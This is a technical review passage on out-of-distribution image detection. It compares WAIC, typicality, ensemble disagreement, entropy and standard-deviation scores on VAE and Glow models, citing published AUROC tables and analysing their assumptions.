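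Watanabe's theorem also assumes that training and test data come independently from the same distribution, which is not true of the inputs an OOD detector is meant to find. *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference* (2021) generalizes WAIC to weighted settings, including covariate shift, where test inputs follow a different distribution from the training inputs. But choosing suitable weights requires some knowledge of the new distribution, and in OOD detection there are no examples of it to use.

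Watanabe warns that WAIC's equivalence with cross-validation may fail if the posterior approximation is poor, and five trained networks are a very rough approximation. A true posterior would weight them by how well they fit the training data. If two Glow models differ by 0.01 bits per dimension, the difference is about 21 nats per image, or more than a million nats over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Based on fit alone, the better network would get essentially all the weight, but the ensemble weights both equally. The variance estimate is also rough because it uses only five values. If the log-likelihoods are normally distributed, its standard error is about 71% of the true variance.

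Better posterior samples would not necessarily help, because models that fit the same data can make the same wrong predictions away from that data. Sheinkman and Wade tested Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method for sampling from the posterior, in curve-fitting experiments. For wide networks, it became very overconfident outside the training range, where its uncertainty intervals contained almost none of the true values. The sampler may have explored the posterior poorly, a known difficulty with such networks.

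### The warning about variances above 0.4

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, warn that the correction seems unreliable if the variance for any single observation exceeds 0.4. They say this threshold comes from simulations and no theory supports it.

Vehtari and colleagues tested WAIC on the measured effects of a test-preparation program in eight schools. The model estimates an effect for each school and pulls the eight estimates toward a common mean. They multiplied the measured effects by factors from 0.1 to 4 and compared WAIC with exact cross-validation. The two largely agreed for factors below about 1.5. With larger factors, the model pulled the estimates together less, so each depended mostly on its own school's data. Removing a school then changed the posterior a great deal, and WAIC stayed too close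 to the overly optimistic score on the training data. WAIC started to fail when one of the eight variances in its penalty term passed 0.4.

This is because WAIC only approximates the exact cross-validation score, an infinite series that begins with the mean and variance of the log-likelihood over the posterior. WAIC matches the series through the third term, but its later terms are wrong. The error matters little when the log-likelihood barely varies over the posterior.

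A variance of 0.4 is tiny for images, corresponding to a standard deviation of 0.63 nats, or about 0.0003 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image. Separately trained networks rarely agree so closely. *Generative Ensembles for Robust Anomaly Detection* (Choi and Jang, 2018), the first version of the WAIC paper, contains indirect evidence of how much their log-likelihoods differ. In an ensemble of VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST, clothing images had log-likelihoods of about −230 nats and random noise about −300 or lower, but WAIC ranked the noise as more familiar every time. The variance for noise was negligible, so the variance for clothing must have been at least about 70, or 175 times the 0.4 limit, even though the clothing images came from the training distribution.

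A detector based on WAIC could not work within the limit anyway, because a variance penalty below 0.4 cannot reverse the log-likelihood gap of about 2,290 nats between house numbers and CIFAR-10 test images under Glow. The variance can make a difference only when it is thousands of times too large for WAIC to be a valid estimate of predictive accuracy.

The score can still be useful, because a detector only has to rank images correctly. Vehtari and colleagues use a related diagnostic that measures how heavily a few posterior samples dominate the leave-one-out calculation. They take a high value to mean that the observation is surprising under the model. A large variance could be informative in the same way, but the evidence for the score has to come from detection experiments, since Watanabe's theorem no longer supports it.

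Statisticians have since moved away from WAIC for its original purpose too. In the manual of the R package loo, Gabry, Vehtari and colleagues recommend a form of leave-one-out cross-validation instead because it comes with diagnostics. These diagnostics also need checking. In *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, Vehtari and Bockting (2026) tested error estimates for several such methods on 37 combinations of models and datasets, and found that even refitting the model for every omitted part of the data can go wrong.

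### The 2018 experiments

The table gives AUROCs from the final version of Choi and colleagues' paper. For Glow, it includes the distance from the theoretical Gaussian shell, the baseline described with the typicality test. Omniglot is a dataset of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The flipped images are mirrored or upside-down copies of test images from the model's own dataset.

| Model and training data | OOD images | One model's likelihood | Distance to shell | WAIC |
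|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 7.5 | 74.4 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 75.6 | 22.9 | 99.7 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 93.8 | 12.3 | 95.6 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | Mirrored CIFAR-10 | 50.1 | 46.2 | 50.0 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | Upside-down CIFAR-10 | 50.6 | 44.0 | 50.4 |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 42.3 | – | 76.6 |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 92.0 | – | 98.7 |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | 56.8 | – | 79.6 |
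| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | Mirrored Fashion-MNIST | 59.4 | – | 62.4 |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | Upside-down Fashion-MNIST | 66.8 | – | 74.0 |
| VAE, MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 100 | – | 100 |
| VAE, MNIST | Mirrored MNIST | 84.1 | – | 85.0 |
| VAE, MNIST | Upside-down MNIST | 80.0 | – | 81.3 |

The SVHN result is the most striking because WAIC completely reverses the single Glow's failure. ODIN, a competing method that uses a classifier's confidence and so needs labeled training images, reached 89.9 on SVHN and 85.7 on CelebA. It did better than WAIC on ImageNet, with 98.5.

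The size of WAIC's gain on CelebA is less clear. In the first version of the paper, a single Glow already had an AUROC of 99.7, compared with 99.9 for WAIC. The single-model figures for SVHN and ImageNet are the same in both versions.

WAIC also resisted an attack on one member of the ensemble. Choi and colleagues adjusted random noise to raise its likelihood under one VAE. That VAE's likelihood had an AUROC of 0% when the model was trained on MNIST and 0.1% when it was trained on Fashion-MNIST, while WAIC reached 100% in both cases. The other networks evidently did not assign equally high likelihoods to the adjusted noise. An attacker who knew the whole ensemble could look for inputs with both a high mean and a low variance, and Choi and colleagues concede in the first version of the paper that a sufficient search could plausibly find some.

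On flipped images, by contrast, the networks all fail in the same way. Glow's likelihood does not separate upside-down photographs from upright ones, and the ensemble does no better. This is hardly a fault for mirrored photographs, since a car facing left is as ordinary as one facing right. Upside-down photographs are a fairer test, and ODIN reached 84.2 on them. Flipping an image leaves its brightness and contrast unchanged, so the result fits the idea that Glow's likelihood mostly reflects such low-level properties.

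The results for the likelihood models do not include the mean log-likelihood or the variance as separate scores, so readers cannot tell which part of WAIC was responsible for the improvement on SVHN. It was presumably the variance, since averaging alone did not help Nalisnick and colleagues.

Choi and colleagues tested variance alone with generative adversarial networks, using the discriminator, which learns to separate real images from generated ones. For discriminators trained on CIFAR-10, the variance across the ensemble had an AUROC of 62.3 on SVHN, compared with 68.3 for a single discriminator. On CelebA, the ensemble variance had an AUROC of 74.4, compared with 57.2 for a single discriminator.

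The last experiment used credit-card transactions instead of images. Choi and colleagues trained VAEs on normal transactions only and tested them on 492 normal and 492 fraudulent ones. A single model already reached an AUROC of 94.6, and WAIC raised it only to 94.7. At the threshold that catches 95% of the frauds, the single model wrongly flagged 15.7% of the normal transactions and WAIC 15.2%, a difference of two or three transactions. A classifier trained on examples of fraud reached an AUROC of 99.1 and wrongly flagged 4.0%.

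### Repairing the VAE trained on clothing

The table shows the Fashion-MNIST results after a fix. In the first version of the paper, WAIC did worse than a single VAE's likelihood on every kind of OOD image except the adversarial noise.

| OOD images | One VAE, first version | WAIC, first version | One VAE, final version | WAIC, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40.4 | 14.2 | 42.3 | 76.6 |
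| NotMNIST | 95.3 | 80.9 | 92.0 | 98.7 |
| Omniglot | 55.0 | 46.5 | 56.8 | 79.6 |
| Random noise | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The failure on noise is the one described above, where the variance was much larger for clothing than for noise. Choi and Jang suspected that the networks were too alike, since they differed only in their random starting weights, and suggested finding a way to make the networks' errors less correlated. They attributed the poor results on other datasets to posterior collapse, in which the decoder learns to ignore the hidden vector.

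The final version gives a more detailed account. Training a VAE minimizes the sum of the distortion, which measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the image, and the rate, which measures how much information the hidden vector carries about the image. Although the VAE trained on clothing reconstructed clothing properly and turned digits into barely recognizable shapes, the distortion was numerically similar for both. Since distortion makes up most of the estimated likelihood, the likelihood could not distinguish digits from clothing.

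Choi and colleagues fixed this by using a β-VAE, which multiplies the rate by a constant β during training, with β set to 0.1. This reduces the penalty for passing information through the hidden vector, so the network learns to reconstruct images more faithfully. The single model's AUROC on MNIST hardly changed, from 40.4 to 42.3, while WAIC's rose from 14.2 to 76.6. The change therefore seems to have mainly affected how much the networks disagree.

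A user of the detector would have had trouble finding this repair. Choi and colleagues had digits and letters to test the original ensemble on, so they could see that it failed. A user has no OOD examples, by the definition of the task, and therefore cannot learn that β = 1 works for a VAE trained on digits but not for one trained on clothing.

The rate can also serve as a detection score. In the first version, it did far better than WAIC, with an AUROC of 97.1 for MNIST under the Fashion-MNIST model. The final version gives 87.1, but its rate results may be unreliable, because all eight for Fashion-MNIST are identical to the appendix's results for a quite different score, the variance of the GAN discriminators. One of the two columns is probably a copying error.

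### Why WAIC should not have worked

Choi and colleagues were puzzled by WAIC's success. High density raises WAIC, so a uniformly gray image should pass the test, just as it does with the plain likelihood. They illustrate this with a Gaussian toy model, in which WAIC is highest at the origin and falls steadily with distance from it, so the score fails to flag points near the center, where almost no samples lie.

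A version with an unknown mean shows how little the variance term changes. Suppose the data are Gaussian with unit variance in each of d dimensions, and n training points determine the posterior for the mean. For a point at distance r from the training average, the mean log-likelihood is a constant minus r²/2, and the variance over the posterior is another constant plus r²/n. So

WAIC(x) = C − r²/2 − r²/n

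where C is the same for every point. Both terms favor the center. The density is highest there, and the posterior samples agree most closely there too. With 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training points, moving from the typical distance of 55.4 to the center raises the log-likelihood by 1,536 nats and lowers the variance by only 0.06. WAIC ranks all points exactly as the likelihood does, so it has the same AUROC on any OOD dataset.

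The toy model has the correct form and an exact posterior, so all the plausible settings nearly agree over the whole region around the data. In an ensemble of Glow models, networks trained from different starting weights may disagree on images unlike those they were trained on. Choi and colleagues suggest that the likelihoods CIFAR-10 models assign to house numbers are very sensitive to the models' starting weights and design. They also think it is too early to blame typical sets alone for the failure of likelihood on SVHN, and call for measures that combine likelihood with some notion of local volume.

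Their explanation requires only slight disagreement among the five networks. On the 2018 averages, WAIC gives house numbers a lower mean score than CIFAR-10 images once their variance is about 2,290 higher. If the variance for CIFAR-10 were negligible, a standard deviation of 48 nats for house numbers would be enough. That is about 0.02 bits per dimension, whereas the likelihoods of the two datasets differ by a full bit per dimension. Small differences in how the networks were built and trained could therefore determine the result, which may partly explain why Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce it.

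## The disagreement score and the first comparison on Bayesian VAEs

WAIC still rewards high likelihood through its mean term. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato argued that a network's likelihoods are as unreliable on unfamiliar images as a classifier's predictions. Their disagreement score therefore leaves out the level of the likelihood and depends only on how an image's likelihoods compare across an ensemble.

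### Images that would change the posterior

The argument comes from active learning, which studies how to choose new training examples. When examples are hard to obtain, the best one to add is the one that would be most informative about the model's parameters. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato reason that an unfamiliar image would be much more informative than one that closely resembles the training data. A detector could therefore measure how much the posterior over the parameters would change if the new image were added to the training set.

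Bayes' rule gives this change exactly. If D is the training data and x the new image, then

p(θ|D, x) = p(θ|D) · p(x|θ) / p(x|D)

where p(x|D) is the average likelihood of x over the current posterior. Each setting θ becomes more or less plausible according to how its own likelihood for x compares with the average. If all settings give x the same likelihood, the posterior stays as it was, however high or low that likelihood is. If a few settings give x a far higher likelihood than the others do, they take over the posterior. The derivation of WAIC used the same step in reverse, dividing by the likelihood to remove an observation.

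### From normalized likelihoods to a score

In practice the posterior is a set of M sampled models, θ₁ to θ_M. The normalized likelihood of model m is its share of the total:

w_m = p(x|θ_m) / Σ_k p(x|θ_k)

These shares add up to 1, and they are the weights that the M models would have after the update. The score is

disagreement(x) = 1 / Σ_m w_m²

The disagreement score runs from 1 to M, and despite its name, a low value means strong disagreement. The table shows the score for four invented images and an ensemble of five models.

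| Log-likelihoods under the five models | Normalized likelihoods | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −300 under all five | 0.2 each | 5 |
| −300 under four, −320 under one | 0.25 for four, almost 0 for one | 4.0 |
| −300, −301, −302, −303, −304 | 0.64, 0.23, 0.09, 0.03, 0.01 | 2.1 |
| −280 under one, −300 under four | almost 1 for one, almost 0 for four | 1.0 |

When all five models agree, each squared share is 0.04, the squares add up to 0.2, and the reciprocal is 5. When one model has nearly all the weight, the squares add up to almost 1, so the score is also close to 1. Statisticians call this score the effective sample size. It estimates how many independent samples from the updated posterior the reweighted old samples are equivalent to.

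Adding the same number to all five log-likelihoods changes none of the shares, so the score depends on their spread, not their level. The variance of the raw likelihoods can rank inputs differently, contrary to a footnote in one version of the paper. Suppose two models give one input densities of 1 and 3, and another input densities of 10 and 14. The variance is 1 for the first pair and 4 for the second, but the scores are 1.6 and 1.95, so the input with the larger variance has less disagreement, because the score depends on the ratios between likelihoods. For images, the variance of the raw likelihoods would depend almost entirely on level, since raising every log-likelihood by 2,290 nats multiplies that variance by e⁴⁵⁸⁰.

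### Gaps in the information argument

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato also connect the score to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old posterior to the updated one. Estimated from the M models, this divergence is

log [ (1/M) Σ_m p(x|θ_m) ] − (1/M) Σ_m log p(x|θ_m)

which is the same gap that Watanabe used for the correction in the 2007 criterion. They prove that the score reaches its maximum when this divergence is at its minimum, and its minimum when the divergence is at its maximum, provided that no share falls below some tiny positive value.

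The proof covers only the extremes, but a detector also has to rank the images in between, where the two measures can conflict. In the table, the image that one model places at −320 nats scores 4.0 and the image with evenly spaced log-likelihoods scores 2.1, so the score treats the first image as more familiar. But their divergences are 3.8 and 0.8 nats, so the first image would change the posterior more. A single model that gives an image a far lower likelihood than the others do hardly affects the sum of squares, but it strongly affects the average logarithm. The score is therefore sensitive mainly to models that give an image an unusually high likelihood.

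An informative image is not necessarily OOD. Active learning works because some images from the right distribution are also informative, such as a rare style of shoe in a collection of clothing. An ensemble can also agree about an image that it would never generate. In the Gaussian model with an unknown mean, for example, the disagreement score would rate the center as the most familiar point, because the posterior samples agree most closely there. Ignoring the level of the likelihood removes one reason for accepting a uniformly gray image, but the detector will reject it only if the networks disagree about it.

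### One encoder or many

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato trained what they call a Bayesian VAE, which has a posterior distribution over the decoder's weights instead of a single best setting. They obtained an ensemble by sampling weights from this posterior with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the weights as the position of a particle moving over a landscape whose height is the negative log of the posterior, so the particle spends most of its time where the posterior is high. The method estimates the landscape's slope from a small random batch, because computing it exactly would require the whole training set at every step. They used the usual lower bound in place of the VAE's log-likelihood.

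The sampler discarded the weights from the first pass over the training data and stored a set after every later pass. A single run therefore produces an ensemble, which the paper describes as needing not much more computation than an ordinary VAE, whereas WAIC needs a separate run for each model. But consecutive samples from one run may be similar, and a network trained for only one or two passes may be far from the posterior. Part of the disagreement could therefore come from changes during training rather than from uncertainty about the finished model. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato report that their sampling schedule was robust.

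They tested two versions, which differ in how they treat the encoder. The likelihood estimate for an image averages p(x|z, θ)p(z)/q(z|x) over hidden vectors z drawn from the encoder's distribution q(z|x). The single-encoder version fits one encoder in the ordinary way and shares it among all the sampled decoders. However, a single encoder can put high probability on the wrong hidden vectors for images unlike its training data. The many-encoder version therefore samples the encoder's weights too, and pairs each encoder with the decoder stored at the same time.

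The paper concedes that a posterior over encoder weights might seem odd. The encoder helps estimate the likelihood but is not part of the model that generates images, so the exact value of p(x|θ) does not depend on it. In the many-encoder version, some of the disagreement therefore comes from estimation errors, which the argument about the posterior over decoder weights does not cover. These errors may still help detection if they vary more on unfamiliar images.

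### The 2019 comparison

The baselines were the likelihood of a single VAE, WAIC from five separately trained VAEs, the typicality test, and a likelihood ratio. The ratio compares an image's likelihood under the main model with its likelihood under a second model, which is trained on noisy copies of the training images so that it learns mostly their background. All the methods used VAEs with the convolutional architecture of the earlier papers. For each test, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato drew 5,000 ID and OOD images at random from held-out data.

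In two of the tests, the model trains on one dataset and images from another are OOD. The third test uses only Fashion-MNIST. The model trains on eight of its ten classes, and images from the other two are OOD. The researchers repeated this third test for five pairs of held-out classes (T-shirts and trousers, pullovers and dresses, coats and sandals, shirts and sneakers, bags and ankle boots) and averaged the results. Each cell below gives the AUROC followed by the FPR80.

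| Score | Fashion-MNIST→MNIST | SVHN→CIFAR-10 | Held-out clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 55.7 / 70.3 | 57.4 / 63.4 | 56.5 / 68.3 |
| Likelihood ratio | 61.7 / 63.8 | 57.0 / 63.8 | 56.0 / 69.8 |
| Typicality | 48.2 / 83.3 | 39.5 / 85.9 | 48.2 / 80.6 |
| WAIC | 54.1 / 79.8 | 29.3 / 91.2 | 44.6 / 82.7 |
| Disagreement, single encoder | 90.4 / 11.7 | 80.7 / 33.1 | 69.3 / 54.0 |
| Disagreement, many encoders | 92.1 / 8.2 | 81.4 / 31.0 | 68.3 / 55.8 |

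Typicality and WAIC both have a lower AUROC than the plain likelihood in all three tests, and typicality's is below 50 in all three. On SVHN→CIFAR-10, its AUROC of 39.5 means that the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images were usually closer to the training average than those of SVHN test images.

WAIC did even worse on the same pair. Using an ensemble trained on house numbers, it scored a random CIFAR-10 image as more familiar than a random house number about 71% of the time. The plain likelihood did slightly better than chance, so unless averaging over five models reversed that, the variance penalty must have been larger for the house numbers. Choi and Jang had found the same problem in 2018, when disagreement among their VAEs was greater for clothing than for random noise.

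The disagreement score did far better on the two tests with a foreign dataset. Its weakest result was on held-out clothing, where even the better version reached only 69.3, with an FPR80 of 54.0. This test is harder because the held-out classes resemble the rest. With pullovers and dresses left out, for example, the model still trains on coats and shirts. The test is also closer to many real uses, where unfamiliar inputs look much like familiar ones.

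Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato suggest that sampling the encoder helps when the OOD images are very different from the training data, while a fixed encoder generalizes better when they are similar. They base this on differences of 1.7 and 0.7 points in favor of sampling and 1.0 point in favor of a fixed encoder. The explanation is speculative because these differences are small and the table has no error bars.

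### Was the comparison fair?

The experiment changed both the ensemble and the score. WAIC used five separately trained networks, while the disagreement score used posterior samples, and the table doesn't show either score on the other's ensemble. The disagreement score's advantage could therefore come entirely from a better ensemble. Glazunov and Zarras later computed both scores from the same posterior samples, and disagreement still beat WAIC in three of four pairings, so the choice of score matters.

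WAIC may also have been at a disadvantage in training. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato followed the protocol of the first version of the WAIC paper, without the later change of β that brought WAIC to 76.6 for Fashion-MNIST→MNIST. The 54.1 in the new comparison probably understates how well WAIC can perform, although 76.6 would still be well below 90.4.

The low figures for typicality count against it as a score for single images, not against the batch test that Nalisnick and colleagues designed.

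The choice of tests also favored the new method. The likelihood is close to guessing in all three tests, so they cannot show whether the disagreement score is less accurate than the likelihood where the likelihood already works. The table omits the reverse direction, CIFAR-10→SVHN, where the researchers found their VAE's likelihood to be decent. They were also evaluating their own method, and in an early version of the paper they tested five variants of it, which differed in how they sampled and combined encoders and decoders. The later table kept the two with the highest AUROC for Fashion-MNIST→MNIST. This selection cannot explain much of the gap, because even the worst of the five reached 84.2 on that pair, compared with 61.7 for the best baseline.

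An independent test gave more mixed results. Raya (2020), in *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology*, trained Bayesian VAEs with the same kind of sampler, as well as ensembles of separately trained VAEs. On simple image datasets, the Bayesian VAE was more robust than an ordinary VAE in cases where the ordinary VAE's likelihood failed. The separately trained ensemble gave similar results, which is some evidence that posterior sampling was not essential. But in some cases the models varied about as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones, and neither kind of ensemble succeeded at the thesis's main task of detecting tumors after training on images of healthy tissue.

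### Disagreement between classifiers

The same idea applies to a classifier with a posterior over its weights. In *Logit Disagreement*, Raina (2025) asks how much that posterior would change if the new image were added to the training set with the classifier's predicted label. By Bayes' rule, this depends on how much networks sampled from the posterior differ in the probability they give to that label.

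Class probabilities are often overconfident on unfamiliar images, so Raina replaced them with logits, the raw outputs that the network converts into probabilities. The method takes the logit of the predicted class from each of 500 sampled networks, replaces any negative value with a tiny positive one, and applies the disagreement formula. It needs no retraining. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, however, Raina multiplied the standard deviations of the last layer's weights by 100 at test time to make the samples vary more, so the disagreement there depended partly on this adjustment.

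Raina trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested each on four OOD datasets. The usual measure of a classifier's epistemic uncertainty is mutual information, which is how much the true label would be expected to reveal about the weights. Logit disagreement had a higher AUROC than mutual information in seven of the eight comparisons and about the same AUROC on CIFAR-100. When the classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on SVHN, logit disagreement raised the AUROC from 94.8 to 96.8. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of CIFAR-10 images, it missed 16.1% of SVHN images, compared with 33.6% for mutual information.

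Logit disagreement did about as well as predictive entropy, the entropy of the averaged class probabilities, with a higher AUROC on four of the eight datasets and a lower one on the other four. Predictive entropy also rises when the image itself is ambiguous, so in theory it should be the worse detector when familiar images are often ambiguous, but these experiments did not test such a case.

Substituting logits weakens the link to the original argument, because Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior by probabilities, not logits. The new score also depends on the average logit. If the 500 logits have a standard deviation of 2, the score is about 481 when their average is 10 and 400 when it is 4, although the networks differ by the same amount in both cases. Raina notes that the largest logit of a single network is already a strong detector of unfamiliar images. The tables do not include the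 average logit as a separate score, so some of the improvement over mutual information may come from the size of the logits rather than from disagreement between the networks.

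## Entropy and standard deviation of the ensemble's likelihoods

In 2022 Glazunov and Zarras computed the mean log-likelihood, WAIC, typicality and disagreement scores on the same sampled networks, so no score could benefit from a better ensemble. They also introduced two scores, the entropy and the standard deviation of an image's likelihoods across the ensemble. One of these two had the highest AUROC in nine of their twelve tests.

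### Three samplers and four directions

The models were Bayesian VAEs with a posterior over the decoder's weights only, so all the decoders sampled from one posterior share an encoder. Glazunov and Zarras sampled the decoders in three ways:

- Bayes by Backprop learns a mean and a standard deviation for every decoder weight instead of a single value. Drawing each weight independently from its own Gaussian gives a new decoder.
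- Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) is the particle-like sampler that Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato had used, and the new experiment kept their settings.
- Stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian (SWAG) trains an ordinary VAE and records how its weights move during training. It then fits a Gaussian to the recorded weights, centered on their average, and draws new decoders from it.

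Every model trained for 1,000 passes through its dataset. Training took 1,628 minutes with Bayes by Backprop, 1,473 with SGHMC and 371 with SWAG, compared with 345 for an ordinary VAE. Even the two slowest methods took less time than training five or more networks separately would.

The researchers drew 200 decoders from each posterior and estimated the log-likelihood of 5,120 test images under each one. They tested MNIST against Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 against SVHN, training on each dataset in turn. They applied the typicality score to single images, which they considered the most realistic use of a detector.

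### Two more measures of spread

The entropy score uses the same normalized likelihoods w_m as the disagreement score:

entropy(x) = −Σ_m w_m log w_m

With 200 models, the entropy is log 200, or about 5.3, when all the models agree, and 0 when one model has the entire share. Low values therefore suggest an OOD image. The entropy is more sensitive than the disagreement score to how the smaller shares are distributed.

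The standard-deviation score skips the normalization and works on the log-likelihoods directly:

s(x) = √[ Σ_m (ℓ_m − ℓ̄)² / (M − 1) ]

where ℓ_m is the log-likelihood of x under model m, ℓ̄ is the average over the ensemble and M is the number of models. High values suggest an OOD image.

Once one model's log-likelihood exceeds the others' by several nats, the entropy is close to its minimum of zero, and a wider spread hardly changes it. The standard deviation has no upper limit, so it can still distinguish a spread of 20 nats from one of 200.

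### Results with Bayes by Backprop and SGHMC

Each cell gives the AUROC with Bayes by Backprop, followed by the AUROC with SGHMC.

| Score | Fashion-MNIST→MNIST | CIFAR-10→SVHN | MNIST→Fashion-MNIST | SVHN→CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | 40.4 / 40.4 | 59.7 / 60.4 | 100.0 / 99.9 | 58.7 / 57.1 |
| WAIC | 59.5 / 55.8 | 61.2 / 62.4 | 100.0 / 99.9 | 64.5 / 62.2 |
| Typicality | 40.5 / 41.0 | 63.7 / 64.4 | 100.0 / 99.9 | 44.6 / 43.4 |
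| Disagreement | 96.4 / 95.3 | 81.2 / 80.4 | 99.0 / 97.3 | 85.2 / 85.3 |
| Entropy | 98.0 / 97.3 | 84.8 / 84.6 | 99.4 / 98.5 | 87.8 / 87.9 |
| Standard deviation | 99.6 / 99.6 | 90.0 / 92.5 | 100.0 / 99.9 | 93.3 / 94.7 |

For the models not trained on MNIST, the three dispersion scores range from 80.4 to 99.6 and the other three scores from 40.4 to 64.5. In all eight tests, the standard deviation performs best of the dispersion scores, followed by entropy and then disagreement.

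The scores also differ widely at a fixed detection rate. For CIFAR-10→SVHN with SGHMC, the FPR80 was 12.3 for the standard deviation, 29.1 for entropy, 40.6 for disagreement and 55.1 for WAIC.

The ranking of the two new scores depends slightly on the measure. Glazunov and Zarras also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes what share of a detector's selections are correct as it selects more inputs. For CIFAR-10→SVHN with Bayes by Backprop, entropy scores higher than the standard deviation on this measure, 88.2 to 85.8.

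WAIC has a higher AUROC than the mean log-likelihood in all eight tests. The gain is 0.01 points in both tests with models trained on MNIST, where there was almost no room for improvement, and between 1.4 and 2.0 points for CIFAR-10→SVHN. It is more than 5 points for SVHN→CIFAR-10, and 15.4 and 19.1 points for Fashion-MNIST→MNIST. Even with the largest gain, WAIC's AUROC is only 59.5, while the standard deviation's is 99.6 in the same test.

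Typicality's results are more mixed when compared with the mean. Its AUROC is about 4 points higher for CIFAR-10→SVHN but about 14 points lower for SVHN→CIFAR-10, where it is below 50, as it was in Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's results.

The results for models trained on MNIST barely help in choosing a score, because every score reaches at least 97.3. The two lowest figures are for disagreement and entropy with SGHMC, so ignoring the level of the likelihood slightly worsens detection when that level is already an excellent indicator.

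Glazunov and Zarras chose their two scores after seeing how the older ones performed, then evaluated them on the same dataset pairs. This could have favored the new scores, but neither formula contains anything to tune, and the lead over WAIC and typicality is probably too large for selection to explain. The smaller differences among the three dispersion scores are less certain because the paper gives no error bars. Its tests also pair datasets with quite different contents, unlike the 2019 test on held-out classes of clothing, where the disagreement score did much worse.

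### Why WAIC stayed close to the mean

Glazunov and Zarras attribute the weak results to scores that depend on the level of the likelihood. Typicality depends only on this level, while WAIC adds variation between images to variation between the models in an ensemble. Log-likelihoods differ greatly between images, even within a dataset, but the models may differ only slightly on any single image, so in WAIC the differences between images can hide the differences between models.

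The researchers expect the problem to grow with the complexity of the training data. They report that the range of likelihoods is at least twice as wide for Fashion-MNIST as for MNIST. Glazunov (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the 2022 study, repeats the argument and contrasts WAIC's success on MNIST with its failure on CIFAR-10. But the success on MNIST is weak support for the argument, because the mean log-likelihood succeeds there without the variance term.

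The way these VAEs score pixels makes large differences between images likely. For each pixel value x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the decoder outputs a number p, also between 0 and 1. The pixel then contributes

x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p)

to the log-likelihood. This is the Bernoulli formula, which suits pixels that are either black or white. If x is 0 or 1, a perfect prediction contributes 0 nats. If x is 0.5, the best possible prediction is p = 0.5, which still contributes −0.69 nats. A color image of 3,072 mid-gray values therefore cannot have a log-likelihood above −2,129 nats, however well the decoder reconstructs it, while an image made only of extreme values could in principle approach 0.

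Handwritten digits consist mostly of nearly black and nearly white pixels, while clothing contains much more gray. This difference probably contributes to the mean log-likelihood's AUROC of 40.4 for Fashion-MNIST→MNIST.

The penalty for gray pixels depends only on the image, so it lowers the log-likelihood by the same amount under all 200 decoders. It cancels exactly in the standard deviation, the entropy and the disagreement score, but remains in the mean log-likelihood, WAIC and typicality. This supports the researchers' explanation, at least for VAEs with this pixel formula.

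The AUROCs for the color images fit the explanation too. With Bayes by Backprop, WAIC scored 61.2 for CIFAR-10→SVHN, close to the mean's 59.7 and far from the standard deviation's 90.0. If the variance had decided the ranking, WAIC would have matched the standard deviation, because the variance is its square and ranks images in the same order. The explanation fits Fashion-MNIST→MNIST less well. The paper describes the variation between models as completely lost in WAIC, but the variation raised the AUROC there by 19 points.

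### SWAG, where the variance took over

The results with SWAG contradict the explanation for two of the four directions. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Score | Fashion-MNIST→MNIST | CIFAR-10→SVHN | MNIST→Fashion-MNIST | SVHN→CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | 25.1 | 60.3 | 96.8 | 59.0 |
| WAIC | 19.9 | 64.3 | 80.4 | 62.8 |
| Typicality | 56.4 | 64.9 | 94.9 | 44.3 |
| Disagreement | 80.0 | 73.3 | 94.9 | 77.6 |
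| Entropy | 82.5 | 76.5 | 95.7 | 80.0 |
| Standard deviation | 19.9 | 71.3 | 80.4 | 59.3 |

WAIC and the standard deviation have the same AUROC to two decimal places in both grayscale directions, 19.90 in one and 80.37 in the other. If the test used 5,120 images from each dataset, each AUROC covers about 26 million pairs of images, and a difference of 0.01 points would be about 2,600 pairs. The two matches are therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence. The variance must have differed so much between images that the mean had almost no effect on WAIC's ranking.

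The other measures do not match. For Fashion-MNIST→MNIST, the FPR80 is 99.83 for WAIC and 94.42 for the standard deviation. Two scores that rank the images identically could still differ like this if the researchers counted ID images as positives for WAIC, where high values mean familiar, and OOD images as positives for the standard deviation, where high values mean unfamiliar. Swapping the two classes and reversing the ranking leaves the AUROC unchanged but generally changes the FPR80 and the area under the precision–recall curve. If the researchers did this, their FPR80 figures for the standard deviation are not strictly comparable with those for WAIC, disagreement and entropy.

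With SWAG, WAIC failed on Fashion-MNIST→MNIST because it followed the variance across the sampled decoders. That variance was usually higher on clothing, which the model had trained on, than on digits (AUROC 19.9). For MNIST→Fashion-MNIST, the variance was usually higher on the out-of-distribution images, as it should be, but it separated the two datasets less well than the likelihood did. It lowered WAIC's AUROC to 80.4, compared with 96.8 for the mean alone.

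WAIC subtracts a variance, measured in squared nats, from a mean measured in nats, and the formula doesn't keep the two on a similar scale. If every model's deviation from the ensemble average doubles, the penalty quadruples. The term that differs more between images determines their ranking. With Bayes by Backprop and SGHMC, this was mostly the mean, although the variance would have been the better score. With SWAG on grayscale images, it was the variance, although the mean would have been better.

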